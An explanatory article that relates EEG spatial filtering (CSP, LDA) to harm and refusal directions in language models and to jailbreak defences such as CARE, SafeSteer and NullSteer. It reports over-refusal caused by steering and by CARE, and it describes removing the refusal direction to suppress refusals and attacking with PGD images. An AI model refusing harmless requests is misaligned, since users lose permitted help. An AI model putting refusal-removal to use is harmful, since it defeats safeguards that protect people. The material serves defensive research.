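# What brain-computer interface filter design teaches about finding harm and refusal directions in language and vision-language models

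## What do brain-signal filters and harm directions each try to find?

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as moving a cursor, without using the muscles. Many of these interfaces use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The relevant activity is usually weak and reaches many electrodes at once, so engineers use spatial filters to combine the electrode signals into a few cleaner ones. A spatial filter is a set of weights, one per electrode. Common spatial patterns (CSP), a popular method for choosing the weights, finds filters whose output varies strongly during one mental state and weakly during another.

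Researchers who study language models have a similar problem. A model computes long vectors of numbers as it processes text, and researchers look for directions along which the vectors for harmful and harmless requests differ, or along which shifting the vectors makes the model refuse. At least one paper, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), solves the CSP equation itself for malicious and benign inputs to models that take images as well as text.

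### What an electrode records

A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect at the scalp. Hallez, Vanrumste and colleagues (2007) explain in *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* that an electrode detects the summed activity of many neurons that are active together. This signal comes mainly from postsynaptic potentials, the small voltage changes in a neuron when it receives input from another. They last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap. The spikes that neurons fire are much larger but so brief that they rarely coincide. The neurons that produce the signal also lie parallel to each other, at right angles to the brain's surface, so their electric fields add up instead of cancelling.

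Current then spreads through brain tissue, skull and scalp, and every electrode picks up a mixture of sources. At EEG frequencies the mixing happens without delay. The voltages at one instant are therefore a weighted sum of the source strengths at that instant, which Hallez and colleagues write as

V = GD + n

where D holds the source strengths, G the weight with which each source reaches each electrode, and n the noise. The blur is considerable. Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis*, cite a simulation in which sources within 3 cm of an electrode supplied only half of its signal. Extra electrodes help only up to a point: the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts the limit of EEG's spatial resolution at 10 to 20 mm, even with many sensors. But because the mixing is a weighted sum, another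 weighted sum can partly undo it, and that is the job of a spatial filter.

### Why imagined movement changes a variance

In motor imagery, a person imagines moving a hand or foot without moving it. At rest, the brain areas that control and sense movement produce a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, called the mu rhythm. Real or imagined movement weakens this rhythm, an effect called event-related desynchronization. Each side of the brain controls the opposite hand, so the side where the rhythm weakens indicates which hand the person is imagining moving.

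Yang, Rong and colleagues (2025) recorded 62 people, or *subjects*, for *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface*. Each subject came in on three days, and each visit is a *session*. In the two-hand version of the task, a session held 200 *trials*. Each trial lasted 7.5 seconds, with 1.5 seconds of cue, 4 seconds of imagining a left or right grasp, and 2 seconds of rest. Averaged over subjects, imagining a left-hand grasp lowered the amplitude at electrode C4, over the right motor cortex, and raised it at C3, over the left. Imagining a right-hand grasp had the opposite effect.

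A band-pass filter keeps only a chosen range of frequencies. Its output swings around zero whether the rhythm is strong or weak, so the average voltage doesn't show the rhythm's strength. A stronger rhythm produces larger swings, which can be measured by the variance. The variance of a signal with zero mean is its average squared value, and for a band-pass filtered signal this equals the power in that frequency band. If the rhythm's amplitude halves, the mean stays at zero and the variance falls to a quarter.

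Even so, the change is hard to see in a raw channel. Blankertz and colleagues show a recording in which a single electrode over the right motor area had a peak near 9 cycles per second that barely differed between left-hand and right-hand imagery. They traced that peak to the visual cortex. A CSP filter on the same data revealed a second peak near 12 cycles per second, from the sensorimotor rhythm, that distinguished the two kinds of imagery well.

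### How CSP picks its filters

Let x(t) be the vector of electrode voltages at time t, after band-pass filtering, and let w be a spatial filter. The filtered signal is the single number w'x(t), where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. Let C1 and C2 be the covariance matrices of the two classes, say left-hand and right-hand imagery. A covariance matrix holds the variance of each electrode on its diagonal, and off the diagonal it records how pairs of electrodes vary together. The variance of the filtered signal is w'C1w in class 1 and w'C2w in class 2, and CSP looks for the filters that make the ratio of the two as large or as small as possible:

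J(w) = w'C1w / w'C2w

Lotte and Guan (2011), in *Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs*, give a short derivation. Doubling w leaves the ratio unchanged, so one may fix the scale by requiring w'C2w = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, the solution takes two lines:

L(w, λ) = w'C1w − λ(w'C2w − 1)

∂L/∂w = 2C1w − 2λC2w = 0, and so C1w = λC2w

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by w' shows that λ is the variance ratio which the filter w achieves.

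Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances 4 and 1 in class 1, and 1 and 2 in class 2, so C1 = diag(4, 1) and C2 = diag(1, 2). The solutions are w = (1, 0) with λ = 4 and w = (0, 1) with λ = 0.5. Every other filter has a ratio between these two; equal weights, for instance, give 5/3. A ratio of 0.5 is as informative as a ratio of 2, because it means class 2 has twice the variance of class 1. A ratio near 1 is useless because the classes then have nearly the same variance. Since either class may have the larger variance, CSP keeps filters from both ends of the list. Blankertz and colleagues usually take three from each end, then pass the logarithm of each filtered signal's variance to a linear classifier. The classifier misses real differences if it gets too few filters and can overfit if it gets too many.

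That example is too easy in one respect, because each channel carries its own source. Suppose instead that electrode 1 records the sum of both sources and electrode 2 records only the second. The covariance matrices become

C1 = [5 1; 1 1] and C2 = [3 2; 2 2]

with semicolons between rows. Electrode 1 alone now has a ratio of only 5/3. The filter (1, −1) subtracts electrode 2 from electrode 1, recovers the first source, and brings the ratio back to 4. (The filter is not the same vector as the pattern (1, 0), along which that source enters the electrodes.) Blankertz and colleagues prove the general rule: any invertible re-mixing of the channels leaves the CSP outputs unchanged, apart from their sign.

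CSP is no longer the most accurate method. On the two-hand task of Yang and colleagues, CSP with a standard classifier averaged 61% correct, while EEGNet, a small neural network, averaged 85%. Guessing would score 50%. CSP is still used as a benchmark and as a component, and *Design and Decoding of a Novel Steering Motor Imagery Paradigm*, from September 2026, sets out the same ratio. CSP appeals to researchers partly because they can plot its solution on a map of the scalp and check whether it makes physiological sense.

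### Activations and the difference in means

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector that every layer adds to. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and token is an *activation*. In the mid-sized open models that most of these studies use, an activation has a few thousand coordinates.

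To find a direction related to harm, researchers need a contrast set: one group of prompts with the property and one without. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful instructions from collections built for safety testing and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Chat models wrap each instruction in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the instruction before the answer starts. By then the model has processed the whole request and has not begun to reply. Arditi and colleagues took activations at those tokens, and for each layer and token position computed

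r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

This is the *difference in means*. It uses no covariance matrix. On band-pass filtered EEG it would return roughly zero, because both averages are near zero. Activations are not filtered this way, so their averages can differ a great deal.

The formula yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token, typically dozens or hundreds in total. Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose among them, testing how well each candidate suppressed or induced refusals and how little it changed other behaviour. The vector they report therefore depends on these behavioural tests as well as the subtraction. The method is still standard, though the prompts, tokens and selection rules vary. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 300 harmful and 300 harmless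 prompts, and *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, applied it to six open models.

Two interventions test what a direction does. The first adds it to the activation, scaled by a strength α:

x → x + αr

The second projects it out. With r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1, the operation subtracts whatever component the activation has along r̂:

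x → x − (r̂'x) r̂

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the component of x along r̂ is 3. Subtracting 3r̂ from x gives (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues added their vector only at the layer it came from, but projected it out at every layer. They applied both operations to all tokens.

The experiments covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Projecting the direction out made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when Gemma 7B was prompted for three health benefits of yoga, its output was a refusal that described yoga as potentially dangerous. Projection tests whether refusal needs the direction, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusal, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

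A single direction may still not fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of prompt that calls for non-compliance. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes work on eleven such categories, in which steering along any of the directions produced refusals about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased them. When several directions matter, researchers use their span, a harm subspace, instead of a single vector.

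### "This is harmful" and "I will refuse"

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so the two groups of prompts differ both in what they ask and in what the model is about to do. The difference between their mean activations could therefore reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for accepted harmful prompts were close to those for refused harmful prompts, so activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, activations for accepted harmful prompts were instead close to those for accepted harmless prompts, so activations grouped by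 whether the model refused. The paper therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each prompt, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

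A reader of the online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, and that a real refusal would mean declining to answer. The authors replied that they call it the refusal direction because it pushes the model toward tokens that express refusal in context. This is a narrower claim than saying the direction represents a general decision to decline, but the main contrast still holds because only the harm direction changed the model's verdict on the cake.

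The two directions are more separate in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found them most closely aligned around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. Studies also label prompts differently. Arditi and colleagues sorted prompts by content, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, sorted them by whether the model refused, but both called the result a refusal direction. A direction can also serve two purposes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the projection onto a harm direction as a score for detecting harm, and separately adds or removes the direction to see whether refusals change.

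### How the two settings correspond

| EEG | Language model | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Activation coordinate | Same algebra, otherwise loose |
| Trial | Prompt | Close as a labelled example, loose as a source of variance |
| Session | Deployment setting | Loose |
| Subject | Data source or model | Fair for a data source, very loose for a model |

The same eigenvalue problem can be applied to electrode readings and to a model's coordinates, because it requires only vectors. But electrodes have positions on the head, and neighbouring ones record similar signals, while coordinates have no such layout. Some coordinates are also so much larger than the rest that *Risk and Refusal* masks the five largest at each layer before computing a direction. The physics of the head guarantees that EEG sources mix linearly, whereas the idea that models store concepts as linear directions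 is a hypothesis with a good deal of experimental support.

Each trial and each prompt has one label, so they are the natural units for counting data. After preprocessing, a trial from Yang and colleagues is a grid of 58 channels by 1,000 time points, so every trial has its own variance. A prompt measured at one layer and one token, however, gives a single vector. Variance can then be computed only across prompts, and it depends on which prompts the researchers collected.

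The session row is mostly an analogy. *A large EEG dataset for studying cross-session variability in motor imagery* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 25 subjects on five days each. It benchmarks classification within a session separately from classification across sessions, because a subject's signals vary so much from day to day. When a language model's weights are fixed, only its input changes in deployment, for example to another language, another template or a new style of attack. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, has no obvious EEG counterpart.

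Electrode C3 sits over roughly the same patch of cortex in everyone, so data from two people at least share their axes. Activations from two prompt collections also share axes if they come from the same model. Separately trained models don't share axes, so the hundredth coordinate of one is unrelated to the hundredth coordinate of another.

EEG researchers have documented three problems with CSP: it overfits when there are few trials, the signal drifts after calibration, and artifacts such as blinks can dominate a filter.

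## How has a variance-ratio filter been used on a vision-language model?

Fu and colleagues presented CARE, a defence against jailbreaks for vision-language models, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get harmful answers out of a safety-trained model. A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and feeds them to a language model along with the text tokens, so an attacker can use the wording of the prompt or the image, which may contain written instructions or small pixel changes that steer the output. CARE finds directions along which activations vary much more across malicious inputs than across benign ones, and removes those directions from the activations while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

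### Choosing layers and tokens

Fu and colleagues decide where to intervene using causal mediation analysis, which means altering an internal component and measuring how the output changes. They also use three scores to measure how well each layer separates malicious from benign inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL, one of their two test models, all three scores peak at layer 12 or 13.

The defence worked best in the middle layers, though not always by much. On Qwen2.5-VL, the mean attack success rate was 11.5% with the defence in layers 10 to 18, 12.1% in earlier layers and 13.8% in later ones. On LLaVA-OneVision, it was 21.7% with the defence in the middle layers, 26.8% in earlier ones and 23.8% in later ones.

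Within a layer, CARE uses only some of the tokens. For each image token, it computes the similarity to every text token, subtracts the average similarity, and sums the squares of the differences. An image token that is equally similar to every text token scores zero, while one that is much closer to some than to others scores high. The score uses no harm labels, so it measures how closely an image patch relates to the text, whatever the text is about. Fu and colleagues keep the most important eighth of the image and text tokens.

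### The same equation as CSP

They then collect activations on malicious and benign inputs, separately for images and text. The benign images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They subtract each group's own average, compute the covariance matrices C_m (malicious) and C_b (benign), and solve

C_m u = λ C_b u

for the directions u. This is the CSP equation, and λ is again a variance ratio. Fu and colleagues even derive it the same way as Lotte and Guan, with a Lagrange multiplier.

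CARE also follows the usual method for computing common spatial patterns. *Scatter-based common spatial patterns* (2023) describes rescaling EEG data so that a reference covariance matrix becomes the identity (*whitening*), then running an ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance. In the earlier example, now with C_m = diag(4, 1) and C_b = diag(1, 2), dividing the second coordinate by √2 turns C_b into the identity and C_m into diag(4, 0.5). The malicious variances now equal the variance ratios, 4 and 0.5.

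Fu and colleagues don't mention the connection. They cite a general tutorial on eigenvalue problems and nothing on CSP or EEG, so they probably arrived at the method independently.

CARE differs from CSP in which solutions it keeps. *Transferring Spatial Filters via Tangent Space Alignment in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2025) follows the usual EEG practice of keeping both ends of the eigenvalue list. (Its equation has the sum of both covariance matrices on the right-hand side. This changes each eigenvalue from λ to λ/(1 + λ), so 4 becomes 0.8, but doesn't change the filters.) CARE keeps 256 directions, all from the end where malicious inputs vary more. This makes sense for a defence, since removing directions along which benign inputs vary more would mostly damage normal use.

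A larger consequence of the centring step is that CARE misses directions along which malicious and benign activations differ only in their means. Suppose every malicious activation sat five units above every benign one along some direction, with the same spread in both groups. A difference in means would find that direction, but CARE would give it λ = 1 and not select it.

### Removing the subspace

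Where an EEG decoder passes the filtered variances to a classifier, CARE deletes the directions it finds. Let the columns of U be the 256 retained vectors, and let P = I − UU'. For an activation x and a benign reference activation b, the update is

x → Px + β(I − P)b

The first term removes the part of x inside the malicious subspace. The second puts back β times the part that the benign activation has there. In the small example, the retained direction is (1, 0). With x = (3, 1), b = (0.5, 2) and β = 1, the update gives (0.5, 1): the first coordinate now comes from the benign activation and the second is untouched. (Generalized eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular to each other, so P as printed is not a true projection.)

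CARE makes one correction with the image subspace and another with the text subspace, then blends them. If the image correction moves the activation by a distance a and the text correction moves it by a distance b, the image correction gets the weight

w = a / (a + b)

so the larger correction counts for more. Fu and colleagues present this weight as the one that minimizes wa² + (1 − w)b², but it isn't. With a = 3 and b = 1, the expression equals 1 + 8w, which is smallest at w = 0, while the formula gives 0.75. The weight may still work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show why it should.

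A second theorem has a more serious fault. It is meant to bound how much malicious variance survives the removal. With the benign average at zero and y = Px, it reads

y'C_m y ≤ (1 − λ_k) x'C_m x

where λ_k is the smallest variance ratio among the retained directions. The left side can't be negative, because C_m is a covariance matrix. The right side is negative whenever λ_k is greater than 1 and x'C_m x isn't zero. But a ratio above 1 is exactly what CARE is looking for, so the bound fails in the case that matters most. Taking x = (1, 1) in the example gives x'C_m x = 5. Removing the first coordinate leaves y = (0, 1) and y'C_m y = 1. The theorem would require 1 ≤ −15.

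The error is in the last line of the proof, which holds only if the squared components of x along the retained vectors add up to at least x'C_m x. Here they add up to 1, and x'C_m x is 5. The removal still cut the malicious-weighted size from 5 to 1 in this example. A weaker guarantee holds: no direction uncorrelated with the retained ones on benign inputs has a variance ratio above the next eigenvalue on the list, which is 0.5 here. This guarantee covers only the data used to compute the covariance matrices, so CARE's performance on new attacks has to be tested by experiment.

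### How much attack success fell

Fu and colleagues use two benchmarks. JailBreakV combines text jailbreaks carried over from language models with image-based ones. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 harmful domains and delivers requests through generated images, text inside images, both together, or text alone. They also alter ordinary photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts an image step by step until the model tends to produce a chosen kind of output. They use one version of this attack to elicit toxic text and another to elicit compliance with harmful instructions. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful.

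The table below lists attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL in percent. In the PGD columns, the attack can change each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255.

| Defence | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | PGD, toxic text | PGD, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Full CARE | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |
| Text subspace only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Image subspace only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
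| Random subspace | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |

Both subspaces contribute to these large reductions. The image subspace alone does better than the text subspace alone on everything except JailBreakV, where the text subspace does better. The difference is greatest for toxic PGD images, where attack success rises from 4.60% to 46.13% without the image subspace.

In the main comparison on LLaVA-OneVision, CARE lowers attack success from 45.71% to 7.03% on JailBreakV and from 36.48% to 9.13% on MM-SafetyBench. The JailBreakV starting point is doubtful because the ablation table gives 22.03% for the same undefended model and benchmark, while its other three undefended figures match the main table exactly. The lower number looks more plausible for comparison with the ablations, because removing a random subspace gives 23.05%. If the true starting point were 45.71%, removing random directions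 would have halved attack success. CARE's JailBreakV result is 7.03% in both tables, so the relative reduction is either 85% or 68%, depending on the starting point.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. For jailbreak images on LLaVA-OneVision, CARE scores 8.46% in one table and 15.12% in another. The supplement lists 8.46% for Qwen2.5-VL, where the main paper has 10.68%, so someone may have copied the number from the wrong model. These inconsistencies don't change the direction of the result, but they make differences of a few points hard to trust.

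CARE also kept the success rate of two other attack algorithms, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM, below 15% across both models and all tested settings, compared with at least 56% without a defence. On Qwen2.5-VL, however, at least one other method did better than CARE in three of the eight PGD settings.

The defence has some cost. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, scores fell by 5.73% on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.16% on LLaVA-OneVision. Fu and colleagues suggest that the removal disturbs features the model needs for complex reasoning. The test used only 100 items, so these losses rest on a handful of answers and could easily be larger or smaller. (Adding more varied photographs to the benign set raised general scores slightly.)

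The clearer drawback is over-refusal. On OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, CARE raised the refusal rate from 15.09% to 21.9%. On three easier benign benchmarks, the rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. Part of the protection may therefore come from making the model more cautious about requests that look suspicious, even harmless ones.

### Does the variance ratio deserve the credit?

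Fu and colleagues compare CARE with Refusal Pairs, a difference-in-means method that averages the activation differences between refusing and complying examples and adds the resulting vector. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate with Refusal Pairs was 18.85% on JailBreakV and 30.31% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 6.55% and 8.72% with CARE.

But the two methods differ in almost every respect. Refusal Pairs adds one vector, whereas CARE removes 256 directions, selects influential tokens, treats images and text separately, and restores a benign component. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and the results for ASTRA, another defence in the comparison, suggest that some of them do. Like Refusal Pairs, ASTRA adds a steering vector learned from harmful and safe examples and uses no variance ratio, but it uses attribution to find the relevant parts of the image. It reached 12.30%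 and 15.57%, closing roughly half of the gap on JailBreakV and more than half on MM-SafetyBench.

The comparison with ProFS, a subspace method built for text-only models, is mixed. On Qwen2.5-VL, ProFS left attack success at 16.30% on JailBreakV and 13.39% on MM-SafetyBench, and full CARE did better on both. CARE with only its text subspace did better than ProFS on JailBreakV, at 10.71%, but much worse on MM-SafetyBench, at 26.73%. So CARE's overall advantage over ProFS depends heavily on handling images as well as text, and it's hard to see a consistent benefit from the eigenvalue problem itself.

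The random-subspace control shows that the choice of directions matters and that the rest of the method isn't enough on its own. But it is a fairly easy control to beat. If an activation has 4,000 coordinates, a random set of 256 perpendicular directions contains only 6.4% of its squared length on average. A learned subspace might contain far more, and deleting that much of an activation could disrupt an attack even if the deleted directions had no specific connection to harm.

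A better experiment would keep CARE's layers, tokens, number of directions, strength and blending, and change only how it picks the subspace. One version could use the leading principal components of the malicious activations, which don't account for benign variance, and another could use the difference in means. If the variance ratio still performed better when every version removed the same amount, it would explain the gain.

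*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea more cleanly in text models. Its method selects directions with a large *difference*, rather than a large ratio, between the target class's variation and the average variation of other classes. Variances of 4 and 1 have a ratio of 4 and a difference of 3, while variances of 100 and 50 have a ratio of only 2 but a difference of 50. CSP and CARE would rank the first direction higher, and this method would rank the second higher if it weighted the classes equally. This method also measures variation around the mean of all the class means, so it keeps the shift between classes that CARE's centring removes.

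In one experiment they skewed the training data for ten concepts so that about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Steering with the plain mean shift scored 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, down from 0.565 with balanced data. Projecting the same shift onto their subspace raised the score to 0.543. It also reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071, which supports their explanation that the projection removes the unwanted topic. This is good evidence that contrasting second-order statistics can remove unwanted content from a direction. But the concepts were unrelated to jailbreaks and the method is not a variance ratio, so the result only makes CARE's central step more plausible.

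### Two other ways to build a subspace

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) start with a safety prefix, a short text that reminds the model to behave as a responsible assistant. They run each input with and without the prefix and subtract the activations to get one raw steering vector per input. They stack the vectors from malicious and benign inputs into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix. The calculation doesn't use a class ratio. They keep a few of the strongest directions, and five worked best.

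For each new input, SafeSteer computes a raw vector, amplifies the part inside this subspace and weakens the rest. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the input is malicious, and this probability sets the strength of the steering. SafeSteer reverses the vector's direction for inputs that look benign.

On LLaVA-v1.5, an older model than the one in the CARE tests, average attack success across eight input types fell from 62.8% to 5.9%. Zeng and colleagues added the components one at a time, which shows that little of this drop came from the subspace. The safety prefix alone reduced attack success to 21.2%, but it also ruined the model's usefulness until the classifier restricted it to suspicious inputs. Adding the raw steering vector reduced attack success to 13.4%, and refining that vector with the subspace reduced it to 10.9%, or eight fewer successful attacks out of 320.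 The refinement also raised the MM-Vet score from 28.0 to 29.7, so the subspace may be more useful for protecting normal performance than for stopping attacks.

In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce NullSteer. The method collects benign activations as the columns of a matrix H and finds the eigenvectors of HH' whose eigenvalues are zero or nearly zero. These eigenvectors span the null space, where benign activations have almost no component. NullSteer then learns a linear transformation that pushes malicious activations toward those of a refusal, using only their components in the null space. The matrix N that projects onto this space makes NH close to zero, so the transformation leaves the collected benign activations almost unchanged.

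NullSteer is closely related to CARE. In CARE's equation, a direction with some malicious variance and no benign variance would have an infinite ratio, so it would rank first. NullSteer steers only through directions near that extreme. But it doesn't subtract the benign average before computing HH', so it protects the average benign activation as well as the variation around it.

NullSteer reduced attack success on Qwen2-VL from 76.36% to 13.25% under an attack with no limit on pixel changes. ASTRA reached 15.45% in the same test, so most of the reduction was possible without the null-space constraint. The model's MM-Vet score fell only slightly, from 49.13 to 49.02.

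Zhu and colleagues derive the method assuming far more benign samples than coordinates, but they report that in their experiments performance levels off at about eight benign activations. If they literally mean eight, those activations span at most eight dimensions out of thousands. Nearly every direction would then count as null space, and the guarantee would cover only those eight activations and their linear combinations. It would not explain why the method leaves other benign inputs unharmed.

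Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and optimizes against it. On MiniGPT-4, with pixel changes of up to 64 out of 255, attack success was 19.3%, compared with 13.58% for an attacker who didn't adapt and 49.1% with no defence. The Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM results for CARE don't establish how it would perform against such an attacker, because using a stronger attack algorithm doesn't mean the attacker knows which directions the defence removes.

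## Does the harm signal lie in the mean or in the variance of activations?

Fu and colleagues centre malicious and benign activations separately, which removes the difference in means, so CARE works only with the variances. The usual refusal direction is a difference in means and ignores the variances. Which method loses more information depends on how harmful and harmless activations differ.

In text models, the evidence so far favours the mean. The difference in means separates harmful from harmless prompts well, and adding it to activations is enough to cause refusals. It is much less clear whether the variance carries any extra signal about harm. No study appears to have isolated the variance's contribution for harmful requests. The closest study looked at hate speech, and its result is close to what sampling noise would produce.

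### CSP as a measure of difference

Researchers usually present CSP as a ratio of variances. Samek, Kawanabe and Müller (2013), in *Divergence-based Framework for Common Spatial Patterns Algorithms*, proved that it also maximizes a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, this is

D = ∫ p log(p/q) + ∫ q log(q/p)

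The logarithm log(p/q) is large where a value is much more likely under p than under q. The first integral averages it over values from p, and the second averages log(q/p) over values from q. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

The theorem assumes that both classes are Gaussian with mean zero. Each CSP filter's score is the larger of λ and 1/λ. The d filters with the highest scores span the d-dimensional subspace that maximizes D.

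The case of one filter is easy to check. In one dimension, two zero-mean Gaussians can differ only in their variances v1 and v2. With r = v1/v2, the logarithms of the variances cancel between the two integrals and leave

D = ½(r + 1/r − 2)

The divergence is zero at r = 1 and rises as r moves away from 1 in either direction, so the best filter is at one end of the eigenvalue list. Ratios of 4 and 1/4 give the same divergence. For several CSP filters, the divergences add because the filter outputs are uncorrelated in both classes. In the earlier example, the filter with ratio 4 contributes 1.125 and the one with ratio 0.5 contributes 0.25.

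Assuming a mean of zero loses nothing in motor imagery, because band-pass filtering already removes the average voltage, and Blankertz and colleagues also centre each trial before computing a covariance matrix. For a model's activations, the same assumption could discard most of the harm signal.

### Adding the means

Let g be the gap between the two class means along some direction. For Gaussians with any means, the divergence along that direction becomes

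D = ½[r + 1/r − 2 + g²(1/v1 + 1/v2)]

The part with r measures the difference in variance, and the part with g measures the difference in means relative to the spread of each class. CSP uses only the part with r.

Suppose the means are 0 and 3 and both variances are 1. Then r = 1, the variance part is zero, and D = ½ × 9 × 2 = 9. CSP gives this direction a ratio of 1, the same as a direction of pure noise. If instead the means are equal and the variances are 4 and 1, then D = ½(4 + 0.25 − 2) = 1.125, even though the difference in means is zero.

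A mean gap of three standard deviations produces a divergence of 9. For variance alone to produce the same divergence, one class would need about 20 times the variance of the other, so this mean gap is a very strong signal by CSP's standards.

Leaving the classes uncentred does not reliably recover the mean signal, because the result depends on where zero lies, and nothing guarantees that an activation's zero point is in a helpful place. Without centring, CSP compares average squares, which equal the variance plus the squared mean. In the first case these are 1 and 10, so the ratio is 10 instead of 1. If the same two classes had means of −1.5 and 1.5, both average squares would be 3.25 and the ratio would be 1 again.

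The divergence also doesn't show how often single values are misclassified. With means of 0 and 3, a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 7%. When the means are equal and the variances are 4 and 1, the best rule assigns values far from zero to the higher-variance class, and it still misclassifies about 34%. An EEG decoder can do much better because it can compute a variance for each trial, whereas a prompt has only one value per direction. The same variance ratio is therefore far less useful for judging one prompt than for judging one trial. The evidence from a prompt would have to add up over many directions, which is an argument for large subspaces like CARE's.

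A variance direction also has no sign, because the vectors w and −w have the same variance ratio. One can still remove such a direction, but it doesn't show which way to steer a model. A difference in means points from harmless to harmful, so one can steer the model by adding it.

### When both classes have the same covariance

Suppose harmful and harmless activations have different means but share one covariance matrix C. The variance part of the divergence then vanishes for every filter. If d is the difference in means, the divergence along a filter w is

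D = (w'd)² / (w'Cw)

In whitened coordinates, C becomes the identity matrix and the denominator is just the squared length of the filter. The best filter there is the mean difference itself. Converted back to the original coordinates, it is

w = C⁻¹d

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and the filter is a whitened difference in means. If both classes are Gaussian with known means and a known shared covariance, no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

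Whitening can matter a great deal. Suppose electrode 1 records a signal plus noise, and electrode 2 records only the noise. The signal has a mean gap of 3 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 4 in both classes. Then

C = [5 4; 4 4] and d = (3, 0)

The plain mean difference uses only electrode 1 and gives D = 9/5 = 1.8. LDA gives C⁻¹d = (3, −3), which subtracts electrode 2 from electrode 1, cancels the noise they share and raises D to 9. The error rate falls from about 25% to 7%, even though electrode 2 carries no information about the class on its own.

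Brain-computer interfaces use LDA in this way for event-related potentials (ERPs), the brain's voltage responses to events such as a flash. The standard tutorial is Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues (2011), *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*. Its main example is a typing system in which six discs briefly grow in random order while the user attends to one of them. The response has roughly the same timing and shape each time, so the class information is in the mean, and averaging over trials preserves it while the unrelated brain activity cancels out.

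The unrelated activity hardly depends on which disc the user attends to, so the equal-covariance assumption holds quite well. In the tutorial's example, the strongest component had a standard deviation of 54.2 microvolts after attended flashes and 55.5 after the others. LDA also tolerates moderate differences between the covariances. Modeling a separate covariance for each class often works worse because the result is more sensitive to estimation errors.

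So the refusal direction has a closer counterpart in brain-computer interfaces than CSP. The match is not exact, because a plain difference in means leaves out C⁻¹. Blankertz and colleagues show how much this omission can reduce accuracy in a simulation much like the example above. With two informative electrodes, the error was 15%. It rose to 37% when a rhythm from the visual cortex leaked into both, and adding a third electrode that recorded the rhythm lowered it to 16%.

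The drawback is that one has to estimate C. The tutorial replaces the estimate with

(1 − γ)C + γνI

where I is the identity matrix, ν is the average eigenvalue of C, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This is shrinkage. At γ = 0 it gives ordinary LDA, and at γ = 1 the filter is the plain difference in means.

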